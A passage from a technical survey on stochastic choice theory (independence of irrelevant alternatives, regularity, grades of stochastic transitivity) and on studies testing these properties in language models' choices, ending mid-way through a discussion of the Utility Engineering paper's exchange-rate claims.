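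Measuring small shifts by counting answers requires many samples. With n choices of a or b on a menu, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is a's share of those choices. Near even odds this is 2/√n, and the error of the difference between two menus is √2 times as large. A standard error of 0.07 nats, small enough to detect a shift of 0.2, therefore requires about 1,600 choices of a or b per menu. If c gets a quarter of the answers, the larger menu needs about 2,100 answers in total. If a beats b 95% of the time, the number of choices of a or b needed rises to about 8,600 per menu.

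### Adding an inferior portfolio

Buchanan and Foster ran this test on twelve models in June 2026. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two, so an investor who dislikes risk would never want it. For example, if the first portfolio had a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation and the second had a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation, the third might have a 4% return with a 25% standard deviation.

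Each comparison was scored with the index 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the shift in log-odds, in nats, after correcting for label effects. The index is 1 if the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the shift grows. Solving for the size of the shift gives |D| = ln(2/index − 1).

The table converts each model's average index into nats. The true average shift is at least this large, because the index flattens out for big shifts. The last column is the shift divided by κ, the number of nats per unit of utility in the portfolio formula. A unit of utility is worth roughly one percentage point of expected return. Label symmetry comes from the test that offers the same portfolio twice, and a score of 1 means an even split.

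| Model | Label symmetry | IIA index | Shift in nats | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
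| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |

No model satisfies IIA, but the index understates how far some of them depart from it. Llama 3.1 8B does best on the index, with a shift of only 0.16 nats, but its scores barely respond to the portfolios, so that shift is equivalent to about 4 points of return. Gemma 4 does worst, but its shift is equivalent to less than 2 points because its scores are nearly forty times as sensitive to utility as Llama's. Measured in points of return, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite comes closest to IIA by a wide margin.

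The figures for the four Claude and GPT models are less certain than the rest because Buchanan and Foster had to count fifty answers per three-option menu instead of reading the probabilities directly, as they did for the other models. The resulting standard error for one menu is at least 0.28 nats, and 0.65 if the split is 95–5. Sampling error lowers the index even when the true shift is zero, because the index uses the shift's absolute value.

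Whenever one of two portfolios dominated the other, with both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. The largest shifts therefore probably also violate regularity. If two portfolios start at even odds and the gap between them moves by 2.73 nats, regularity can hold only if the inferior portfolio takes at least 47% of the probability, which would make it far more likely than one of the portfolios that dominate it.

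The size of the failure depends on the prompt's wording. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences with a compact list of returns and risks, Gemma 4's shift fell from 2.7 to 1.8 nats. With this wording, Llama 3.1 8B was still the best of the seven open-weight models and Gemma 4 was still the worst.

### Order, labels and reasoning

A bias toward one label decides some real choices in Buchanan and Foster's data, although at one point they describe it as only breaking ties between identical portfolios, which would be harmless. For the seven open-weight models, they recorded how often a model picked the same place in the list after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of pairs with a trade-off between return and risk and in 42% of pairs that the formula rated as equally good.

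The label bias also varies with the portfolios on offer. Qwen 3 8B leaned toward A by 0.30 nats on one set of menus and toward B by about 1 nat on another set from the same grid. Swapping the labels therefore doesn't cancel the bias completely, and what remains could look like a violation of IIA. Buchanan and Foster suspect that models with a strong label bias also tend to fail IIA, but their table supports this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two scores across the twelve models. Gemma 2 has almost no label bias but one of the largest shifts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows the reverse pattern.

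None of the twelve models reasoned before answering. In a separate check, Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning first. The average bias toward A rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.30 toward A to 1.14 toward B. Reasoning also made the scores more sensitive to utility, but the label bias grew by a larger factor in all four models. The check covered label bias and risk aversion but not IIA.

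*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that as lists of candidate answers grow longer, models put more of their probability on the first few. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so it comes from the order of the list rather than a bias toward low numbers.

Order also affects models that act as shopping agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen models, including reasoning models such as GPT-5 and o3, on fifty pairs of products in an online shop. Thirty people chose from the same pairs, and the order of the products changed their choices by 4 percentage points. The agents responded more strongly than the people to order, ratings, prices and sales messages, and some of these effects on the agents exceeded 90 percentage points.

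### Adding a label to a classification task

The most detailed test of IIA uses questions that have a correct answer. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then made 299,463 calls for about $7. Most of the texts were customer requests, and the options were topics, such as reasons for contacting a bank.

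For each text, Rajput and colleagues compared the correct label with the wrong label that Jev rated most likely. They measured shifts on the 647 texts where both labels had at least 5% of the probability. Identical calls to Jev give slightly different answers, so the odds would appear to shift even if the menu had no effect. To correct for this, they ran every menu twice and computed

(shift)² − (average squared difference between repeats)

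If the noise is independent between calls, this equals the square of the true shift on average. They then averaged over texts and took the square root.

On the customer requests, adding one option shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, depending on the option. A shift of 0.3 nats would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. Even an unrelated news topic, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. If the two labels start even and the new option takes that little probability, a shift of 0.2 nats raises one label from 50% to about 55%, which violates regularity as well as IIA. Rajput and colleagues left a direct test of regularity to later work, but their figures imply that violations are common on these texts.

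Adding an option similar to the wrong label took probability mainly from that label. This moved the log-odds toward the correct label by 0.10 nats when the new option was listed last and by 0.18 nats when it was listed first. Adding an option similar to the correct label had no detectable effect on the log-odds when the new option was listed last.

Longer lists made the shift larger. With unrelated options as filler, it grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255.

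Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two models they ran themselves. Kev-4B scores each option separately, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Qwen3.5-4B-Base receives all the options in its prompt, and the researchers took the probability it assigned to each option's name. The accuracy figures are for texts on which the choice was difficult for Jev.

| Model | Shift from one added option | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options |
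|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 nats | 75% | 58% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 nats | 73% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 nats | 55% | 50% |

Kev-4B nearly satisfies IIA because its score for one option can't depend on the others, but it wasn't the most accurate model on long lists. Jev showed the same trade-off when the researchers replaced the list with a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The shifts fell below 0.02 nats, but picking the option with the most probable "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options with each other seems to help a model find the right one.

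These results concern classification, so they provide little evidence about what a model prefers. A shift in Jev's odds may also reflect a sensible reinterpretation of the labels. If a bank's list contains only "card not working" and "card lost", a customer whose card is stuck in a cash machine might fit the first label. Adding "card swallowed by machine" suggests that the bank uses "card not working" for something else, such as a damaged chip. The odds between the two original labels could then change for the same reason that Sen's guest leaves the last apple.

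### Clones and competing wordings

Rajput and colleagues also tested Debreu's objection by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label, which corresponds to the blue bus. The table compares the result with the predictions of Luce's model and Tversky's elimination by aspects.

| | Before | Luce predicts | Tversky predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.656 | 0.49 | 0.656 | 0.640 |
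| Wrong label | 0.344 | 0.26 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| Its paraphrase | – | 0.26 | 0.172 | 0.124 |

When a paraphrase of the wrong label was added to Jev's options, the correct label kept nearly all its probability, as Tversky's model predicts and Luce's does not. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the wrong label's total, instead of half. The correct label's log-odds against the original wording of the wrong label rose by 0.37 nats, while Luce's model predicts no gain and Tversky's predicts ln 2, or 0.69. The paraphrase therefore acted as a partial substitute for the original wording. Kev-4B was much closer to Luce's model. Its correct label lost 0.56 nats against the two wordings combined, compared with the 0.69 that Luce's model predicts for an exact copy.

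Different wordings of the same answer can also split its probability when the prompt lists no options, as "computer" and "PC" do in the 2021 study by Holtzman and colleagues. Labeling each answer with a letter and scoring the letters removes this problem, but it also puts every option in the prompt, where each can affect the scores of the others.

Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, separate these two effects. In one of their examples, a customer asks about the interest rate on a credit card, and the model Laya-421M gives the correct option, card terms, a probability of 0.91 and the option for finding cash machines 0.03. When they added five paraphrases of the cash-machine option, the probability of card terms fell to 0.17.

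Crowding alone can't explain how far the probability of card terms fell. If the scores had stayed fixed and each paraphrase had been as likely as the original, it would have fallen only to 0.79. The scores must have changed, which is possible because Laya-421M reads all the options together. Adding the paraphrases raised the probability of the original cash-machine option from 0.03 to 0.58, which violates regularity.

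Their remedy for crowding is a new output layer that replaces each score z with

z/T − ln c

where c measures how many options in the list resemble this one, counting the option itself. With six identical copies, c is 6, so each copy gets a sixth of its usual weight and together they count as one option. Bobu and colleagues used the same idea for robot paths.

The new layer helps only if the model scores options separately. A small version of Qwen 3 that does so answered 96 of 100 requests correctly. After the researchers added five paraphrases of a wrong option, it answered 57 correctly, and the new layer raised that to 74. Exact copies of the wrong option couldn't have caused the drop, because with fixed scores the correct option would still rank first. Some paraphrases must therefore have scored higher than the correct option.

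For Laya-421M, accuracy fell from 88% to 56%, and the new layer recovered none of the loss. In 32 of the hundred requests, a wrong option had overtaken the correct one before the scores reached the output layer. Ahmmed and Tuhin then stopped the options from influencing each other inside the network and retrained a small part of it. Accuracy with paraphrases rose to 74%, but accuracy on lists without duplicates fell by ten points. They avoided this drop by using the altered network only for lists with very similar options.

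### Decoys that favour one option

Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio is worse than both of the others, so it gives no obvious reason to prefer either. Marketing researchers more often use a decoy that is worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than its competitor. Suppose one phone has more memory and another has a longer battery life. The decoy has as much memory as the first phone but an even shorter battery life. In many experiments, people become more likely to choose the first phone when they see the decoy. This attraction effect violates regularity if the target's probability rises.

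He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models with scenarios about phones, job candidates, holidays and careers. They found six of the eight biases they examined to be prevalent, including the decoy effect. The exceptions were the sunk cost fallacy and group attribution.

Two features of the design weaken this as evidence against random utility. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives essentially the same answer to a prompt every time, so their percentages are shares of different scenarios, not choice probabilities for one menu. A single switch from competitor to target would still violate regularity, but only if the added phone is really a decoy. Their list of possible values includes a decoy price of $600, while the other phones cost $800 or $900. A buyer could reasonably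 want the cheaper phone, and its price might change what she thinks the others are worth.

Similar effects appear when models act in simulated or realistic settings. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers chose between roads. In two of three settings, adding a road that was worse than one of the others shifted traffic toward that better road, even though only 1–2% of travellers took the added road. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which decoys changed which products agents picked in a graphical interface.

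Jev showed no sign of attraction. Adding an option similar to the wrong label lowered that label's probability, whereas attraction would have raised it. But the added labels were only similar to an existing label, not inferior versions of it, so the usual conditions for attraction were missing.

### What a pass or a failure reveals

A model can pass a test of menu independence because of its architecture. Kev-4B scores each option without the others in its input, so its odds would be just as stable with random weights. A model that takes the whole list as input has no such guarantee, so a small shift in its odds is some evidence that its scores reflect something fixed about the options. The scores also have to respond to the options, because a model that always split its probability evenly would satisfy IIA perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B's good result is due in large part to its scores responding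 only weakly to the options.

A model can fail a test of menu independence because of how it processes its prompt. A third portfolio may act as a hint, or it may just add text to the prompt. Experiments can separate some of these explanations. When Rajput and colleagues gave the options neutral names and moved the label text into a description, the shifts were at least as large, so the names alone didn't cause them. When they left the options unchanged and added up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call, the average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.001. For Jev, the shifts come from the list of options rather than extra content in the call. Nobody has run the same controls on the portfolio choices.

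A failure of IIA rules out fixed utilities with independent Gumbel noise, but a model's ranking may still be stable. A shift in log-odds reverses a choice only if it is larger than the original gap and in the opposite direction. In the open-weight models, the gap between portfolios with a real trade-off averaged 4.2 nats, so the typical shift more often changes how strongly a model favours a portfolio than which portfolio it favours.

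The odds between two options can also change while every underlying ranking stays fixed. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) describe a chooser who ranks the options on each attribute, gives them points by rank and averages the results. Suppose she pays equal attention to memory and battery life when choosing between two phones. One has more memory and the other has better battery life, so she is equally likely to choose either. Adding a decoy that ranks second on memory and last on battery life changes the odds. With three options, first place earns three points, second place two and last place one. The phone with more memory gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, its competitor 1 + 3 = 4, and the decoy 2 + 1 = 3, so the odds between the original phones move from 1:1 to 5:4.

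## Grades of stochastic transitivity and the models behind them

An experimenter can also test for stable preferences with menus of a fixed size, by offering every pair from a set of options and checking whether the choices are consistent. If someone always picks x over y and y over z, consistency requires her to pick x over z. When her choices vary, the requirement must apply to probabilities, and theorists have proposed weaker and stronger versions of it.

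Suppose a shopper picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. Under weak stochastic transitivity, she must pick x over z at least 50% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity raises this minimum to 60%, the smaller of the first two percentages, and strong stochastic transitivity raises it to 80%, the larger. All three conditions apply only when the first two percentages are both at least 50%. Strong transitivity implies moderate, which implies weak.

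The triangle inequality applies to any three options in any order:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

For this shopper, the triangle inequality requires only that p(x,z) be at least 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. It is stricter than weak transitivity, which requires at least 0.5, when the first two probabilities add up to more than 1.5. Under Luce's product rule, the odds of 3:2 and 4:1 multiply to 6:1, so she has to pick x over z exactly 6/7 of the time.

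| Condition | p(x,z) after 0.6 and 0.8 | p(x,z) after 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | at least 0.4 | at least 0.8 |
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 0.6 | at least 0.9 |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.8 | at least 0.9 |
| Luce's product rule | exactly 0.857 | exactly 0.988 |

Moderate transitivity always implies the triangle inequality, because p(x,y) + p(y,z) − 1 can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities.

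### Fixed utilities give strong transitivity

In an independent-noise model, the probability of picking x over y depends only on the gap between their utilities:

p(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

F never decreases as the gap grows. The gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. If neither of those two gaps is negative, their sum is at least as large as either, so p(x,z) is at least as large as both p(x,y) and p(y,z). This proves strong transitivity for Luce's model, Thurstone's Case V and every other independent-noise model.

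Strong transitivity doesn't guarantee that such a model fits. Suppose someone picks a over b 70% of the time, b over c 60%, c over d 60%, a over c 75%, b over d 80%, and a over d 90%. These choices satisfy strong transitivity. She picks a over b more often than c over d, so the utility gap between a and b must be larger than the gap between c and d. Adding the gap between b and c to both shows that the gap between a and c must be larger than the gap between b and d. But she picks b over d more often than a over c, so no fixed utilities with independent noise produce her choices.

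### Options that are hard to compare

People often violate strong transitivity when some pairs are easier to compare than others. The statistician L. J. Savage imagined a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose the child can also choose a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, so strong transitivity requires the child to always take it over the pony as well. But the child would probably still be undecided between the pony and the bicycle with the bell.

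*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, collects experiments with the same pattern. In one, Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates which of two rectangles was larger. When two rectangles of equal area but different shapes were compared, the inmates picked each half the time. They correctly picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other. In another experiment, female frogs choosing between recorded mating calls preferred call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. Both results violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity.

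Moderate utility models explain these results by dividing the utility gap by a distance between the two options:

p(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y))

The distance d measures how different the options are. Two similar bicycles have a small distance, so even a small difference in utility makes the choice nearly certain. Like distances on a map, d(x,z) can't exceed d(x,y) + d(y,z), since a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. This gives

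[u(x) − u(z)] / d(x,z) ≥ [(u(x) − u(y)) + (u(y) − u(z))] / [d(x,y) + d(y,z)]

if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z. The right-hand side lies between the ratio for x and y and the ratio for y and z, so it is at least as large as the smaller one. Moderate transitivity follows.

He and Natenzon proved the converse, that any moderately transitive choices between pairs can be reproduced by some utility and distance. Their definition of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter than the usual one, because p(x,z) must exceed the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z) unless all three are equal, but no finite set of data can distinguish the two definitions.

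Nested logit, normal noise with correlations and Tversky's elimination by aspects are all moderate utility models. In the earlier example of elimination by aspects, the car has an aspect of weight 1, both buses share "bus" with weight 0.9, and each colour has weight 0.1. If the blue bus also has Wi-Fi, with weight 0.05, the commuter picks it over the red bus with probability 0.15/0.25, or 60%, because the shared 0.9 drops out. Nothing drops out against the car, so she picks blue over the car with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51%. She still picks red over the car half the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 60% for blue over the car, so the Wi-Fi produces a violation, as the child's bell did.

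Moderate transitivity is much more restrictive than weak transitivity. Suppose x beats y and y beats z 95% of the time each. Under weak transitivity, x could beat z just 51% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. With five options, fewer than one in seventeen of the rankings of pairwise probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity.

### A consistent chooser who fails weak transitivity

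Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an advisor who always meets her student at the place closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings equally often, and each gives her a different ranking of the meeting places:

| Where she teaches | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering building | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
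| Next to the library | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Mathematics building | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak transitivity, even though she follows a complete ranking every day. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for majority votes, with three voters in place of three days.

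The advisor's choices come from a mixture of rankings, so they fit a random utility model, with closeness as the utility. Random utility therefore implies strong transitivity only in independent-noise models, which are the only ones some papers call random utility models. In general, random utility models can violate even weak transitivity.

Mixtures of rankings do guarantee the triangle inequality. If 60% of a shopper's rankings put x above y and 80% put y above z, at least 40% must do both and therefore put x above z. The advisor's probabilities are exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

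Suppose another advisor picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 60% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, so they satisfy weak transitivity. But any mixture of rankings that matches the first two percentages must put the alumni centre above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, so no mixture can match all three. Neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other.

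For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, so some mixture of rankings fits any pairwise probabilities that satisfy all of them. With six or more options, more inequalities are needed. The full list has 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven, according to Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*.

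Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality, so every moderately transitive set of pairwise choices among up to five options fits some mixture of rankings. With six options, it may not. He and Natenzon give a moderately transitive example in which several preferences are certain. A ranking consistent with those preferences can put at most one of 3 above 4, 5 above 1, and 6 above 2. Moderate transitivity allows these three orderings to have probabilities of 0.52, 0.44 and 0.44, which add up to more than 1, so no mixture of rankings fits.

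The next table concerns choices between pairs only. A mixture that fits the pairs may still fail on larger menus.

| Model | Condition it implies | Does the condition guarantee that the model fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Luce | Product rule, and therefore strong transitivity | The product rule does, if no probability is 0 or 1 |
| Independent noise | Strong transitivity | No |
| Moderate utility | Moderate transitivity | Yes |
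| One ranking for majority choices, with ties allowed | Weak transitivity | Yes |
| Mixture of rankings | Triangle inequality | Yes, for up to five options |

### Why counting cycles misleads

An experimenter with limited time might ask about each pair of options once and count cycles. Three options form three pairs, which have eight possible patterns of answers. Two of these are cycles, so someone who flips a fair coin for each answer produces a cycle 25% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* used this baseline to test whether female fish ranked three males without a cycle more often than the 75% expected by chance.

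A cycle rate well below 25% is evidence against coin flipping, but it doesn't show which grade of transitivity holds. The coin flipper satisfies every condition in the table, including the product rule, because all her probabilities are 1/2. Someone with Luce weights of 6, 2 and 1 also satisfies them all, but produces a cycle one time in seven if she answers each pair independently. The advisor who teaches in three buildings violates weak transitivity, but she would never produce a cycle if her student asked about all three pairs on the same day.

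With more options, chance becomes an even worse standard. Flipping a coin for each of the ten pairs in a set of five options produces at least one cycle 88% of the time. With ten options, coin flips almost never give a consistent ranking. If an experimenter concludes that people are transitive unless they produce more cycles than coin flips do, almost everyone will be called transitive.

The number of three-option cycles doesn't measure how far someone is from a consistent ranking either. Given 102 options numbered 0 to 101, a person might prefer the higher number in every pair except one. If she prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, through 1. If she prefers 0 to 101 instead, there are a hundred, although in both cases reversing one answer would make her consistent.

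### Tversky's gamblers

The best-known evidence that people's preferences can be intransitive comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Tversky showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked similar, and the better chance when the chances clearly differed. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

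Tversky selected eight of 18 Harvard students because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. The eight then made choices in five weekly sessions, and one explained afterwards that he had followed almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

The table shows how often Subject 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

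| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | – | – | 80% | 60% |
| d | – | – | – | 85% |

Subject 1 usually chose a over b and b over d, but chose d over a 55% of the time. With twenty answers per pair, that 55% could be sampling error, so Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test. He divided the likelihood of the data under the observed proportions by their likelihood under the closest probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity. Twice the logarithm of this ratio is the test statistic, G². Tversky compared G² with an ordinary chi-square distribution and rejected weak transitivity for five of the eight subjects.

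An ordinary chi-square distribution is wrong for testing inequalities. If a true probability lies exactly on an inequality's boundary, about half of all samples fall on the permitted side, where G² is zero. For a single inequality, the correct distribution gives half its weight to zero and half to a chi-square with one degree of freedom. Subject 5 violated one triangle inequality, with a G² of 0.71. An ordinary chi-square with one degree of freedom exceeds this value 40% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.20. With several inequalities, the correct distribution is chi-bar-square, a weighted average of several chi-squares whose weights depend on the angles at which the boundaries meet.

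Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne published a corrected test in 1985. With the most conservative weights, only one of Tversky's eight subjects still violated weak transitivity significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then changed both the test and the model. They tested a mixture model, in which each subject follows a transitive ranking on every trial but can switch between rankings, as the advisor does. Subject 1 violated six of the twenty triangle inequalities, but only slightly. The largest sum was 1.15, above the limit of 1, and the p-value was 0.34. Only Subject 3 violated the mixture model significantly.

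In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with more accurate weights and with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here is the average probability of the data over the choice probabilities a model allows, divided by the average over all possible choice probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested language models on Tversky's gambles in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a model and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. A model that rules out more can reach a higher factor. With five options, mixtures of rankings allow only 5% of all possible combinations of probabilities, so a good fit can raise the factor to about 20. Weak transitivity allows about 12%, which limits its factor to about 8.5.

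| Condition | Method | Subjects who fail, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | Ordinary chi-square, 1969 | 5 |
| Weak transitivity | Conservative chi-bar-square, 1985 | 1 |
| Weak transitivity | More accurate chi-bar-square, 2024 | 3 |
| Weak transitivity | Bayes factor | 6 |
| Mixture of rankings | Chi-bar-square, 2011 | 1 |
| Mixture of rankings | Chi-bar-square, 2024 | 2 |
| Mixture of rankings | Bayes factor | 3 |

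The same eight people therefore show between one and six cases of intransitivity, depending on the condition and the statistical method. The mixture model's additional failure in 2024 comes from one subject, whose p-value of 0.05 is right at the threshold.

Subject 1's data pass the likelihood-ratio test of the mixture model but fail the Bayes factor test. The likelihood-ratio test uses only the closest mixture of rankings, which fits the data well enough to pass. The Bayes factor is 0.10 because it averages over all mixtures, most of which predict the data badly.

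Ranyard and colleagues also describe Subject 1's choices with a two-parameter formula, in which the log-odds of choosing the larger prize are 2.52 minus 0.98 for each step between the gambles. This gives probabilities of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gambles one, two, three and four steps apart, which closely match the table. The formula violates both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality. Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a formula of this kind, with the same violations, in Subjects 1, 3 and 6. The case for intransitivity is strongest for these three, but Tversky had selected all eight subjects because they seemed likely to be intransitive.

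Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with eighteen people, without selecting them beforehand, and used three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 data sets, two significantly violated the mixture model, both from the same person. In the companion paper on testing transitivity, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that three significantly violated weak transitivity. Testing 54 data sets at the 5% level would produce about this many false alarms. In simulations, their test detected 77% of violations drawn at random, but small violations like Subject 1's are harder to detect.

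### Showing that transitivity holds

A test that fails to reject transitivity doesn't show that transitivity holds, because there may be too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and checking whether the data rule this out. Suppose someone compares each pair 20 times and picks x over y, y over z and x over z 13 times each. These proportions satisfy weak transitivity, but Toyoda's statistic is 1.8, below the 4.2 required at the 5% level. The experimenter would need almost 50 answers per pair, in the same proportions, to conclude that weak transitivity holds.

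Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) read language models' choice probabilities directly in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. An experimenter who can do this can check the inequalities without a significance test. But if the probabilities are all 0 or 1, every grade becomes ordinary transitivity. Someone who always picks x over y and y over z must always pick x over z to satisfy any of the three grades or the triangle inequality. A model that is nearly certain of every answer can still violate strong transitivity, for example with probabilities of 0.999, 0.990 and 0.995, but twenty answers per pair would be too few to detect this.

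For single-token answers, changing the temperature rescales all the log-odds without changing their order, so weak, moderate and strong transitivity each hold at every positive temperature or at none. The triangle inequality can hold at some temperatures and fail at others. A model with probabilities of 2/3 around a cycle satisfies it, but halving the temperature raises each probability to 0.8, and the sum becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, above the limit of 1. Doubling the temperature changes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55. The sum falls from 1.2 to 0.95, so a mixture of rankings can produce the new probabilities but not the original ones.

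## Transitivity tests on language models: one noisy ranking or several

If a language model applies one stable ranking with some noise, a single set of utilities should predict its choice between any two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such utilities in 18 open-weight and five proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring it to reply with A or B. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used an adaptive procedure to pick the pairs likely to be most informative.

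They then gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independent of the others. The model's choice probabilities are then

p(x,y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Thurstone's Case V is the special case in which all the variances are equal. With unequal variances, strong transitivity can fail. Suppose x and y have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the mean of x is 1 higher, so x wins 84% of the time. A third outcome z has a mean 0.2 below that of y but a standard deviation of 4. Then y beats z 52% of the time and x beats z only 62% of the time, while strong transitivity would require 84%. Moderate transitivity always holds, because the square root behaves like the distance in He and Natenzon's models.

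More capable models came closer to having a single ranking. In the largest ones, the chance that three sampled outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than those of small models. Larger models also chose more decisively.

That last finding complicates the other two, because a chooser who becomes more decisive produces fewer cycles even if her ranking stays the same. Someone with Luce weights of 6, 2 and 1 for three options produces a cycle 14% of the time. Doubling all her log-odds lowers this to 4%, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.1%, although her choices fit Luce's model exactly in all three cases. Small models may therefore have rankings as coherent as those of large models, but with more noise. The evidence that the largest models have coherent rankings is stronger, because confident answers that didn't fit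 a ranking would produce many cycles, and these models produce very few.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's internal representation of that outcome. In large models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the representation of an outcome contains much of what determines its rank, regardless of which alternative it is compared with.

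### From a ranking to an exchange rate

The paper's most striking claims concern the size of the utilities, not their order. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o is willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtained this figure by fitting a curve for each country, in which saving N people has a utility of

U(N) = a ln N + b

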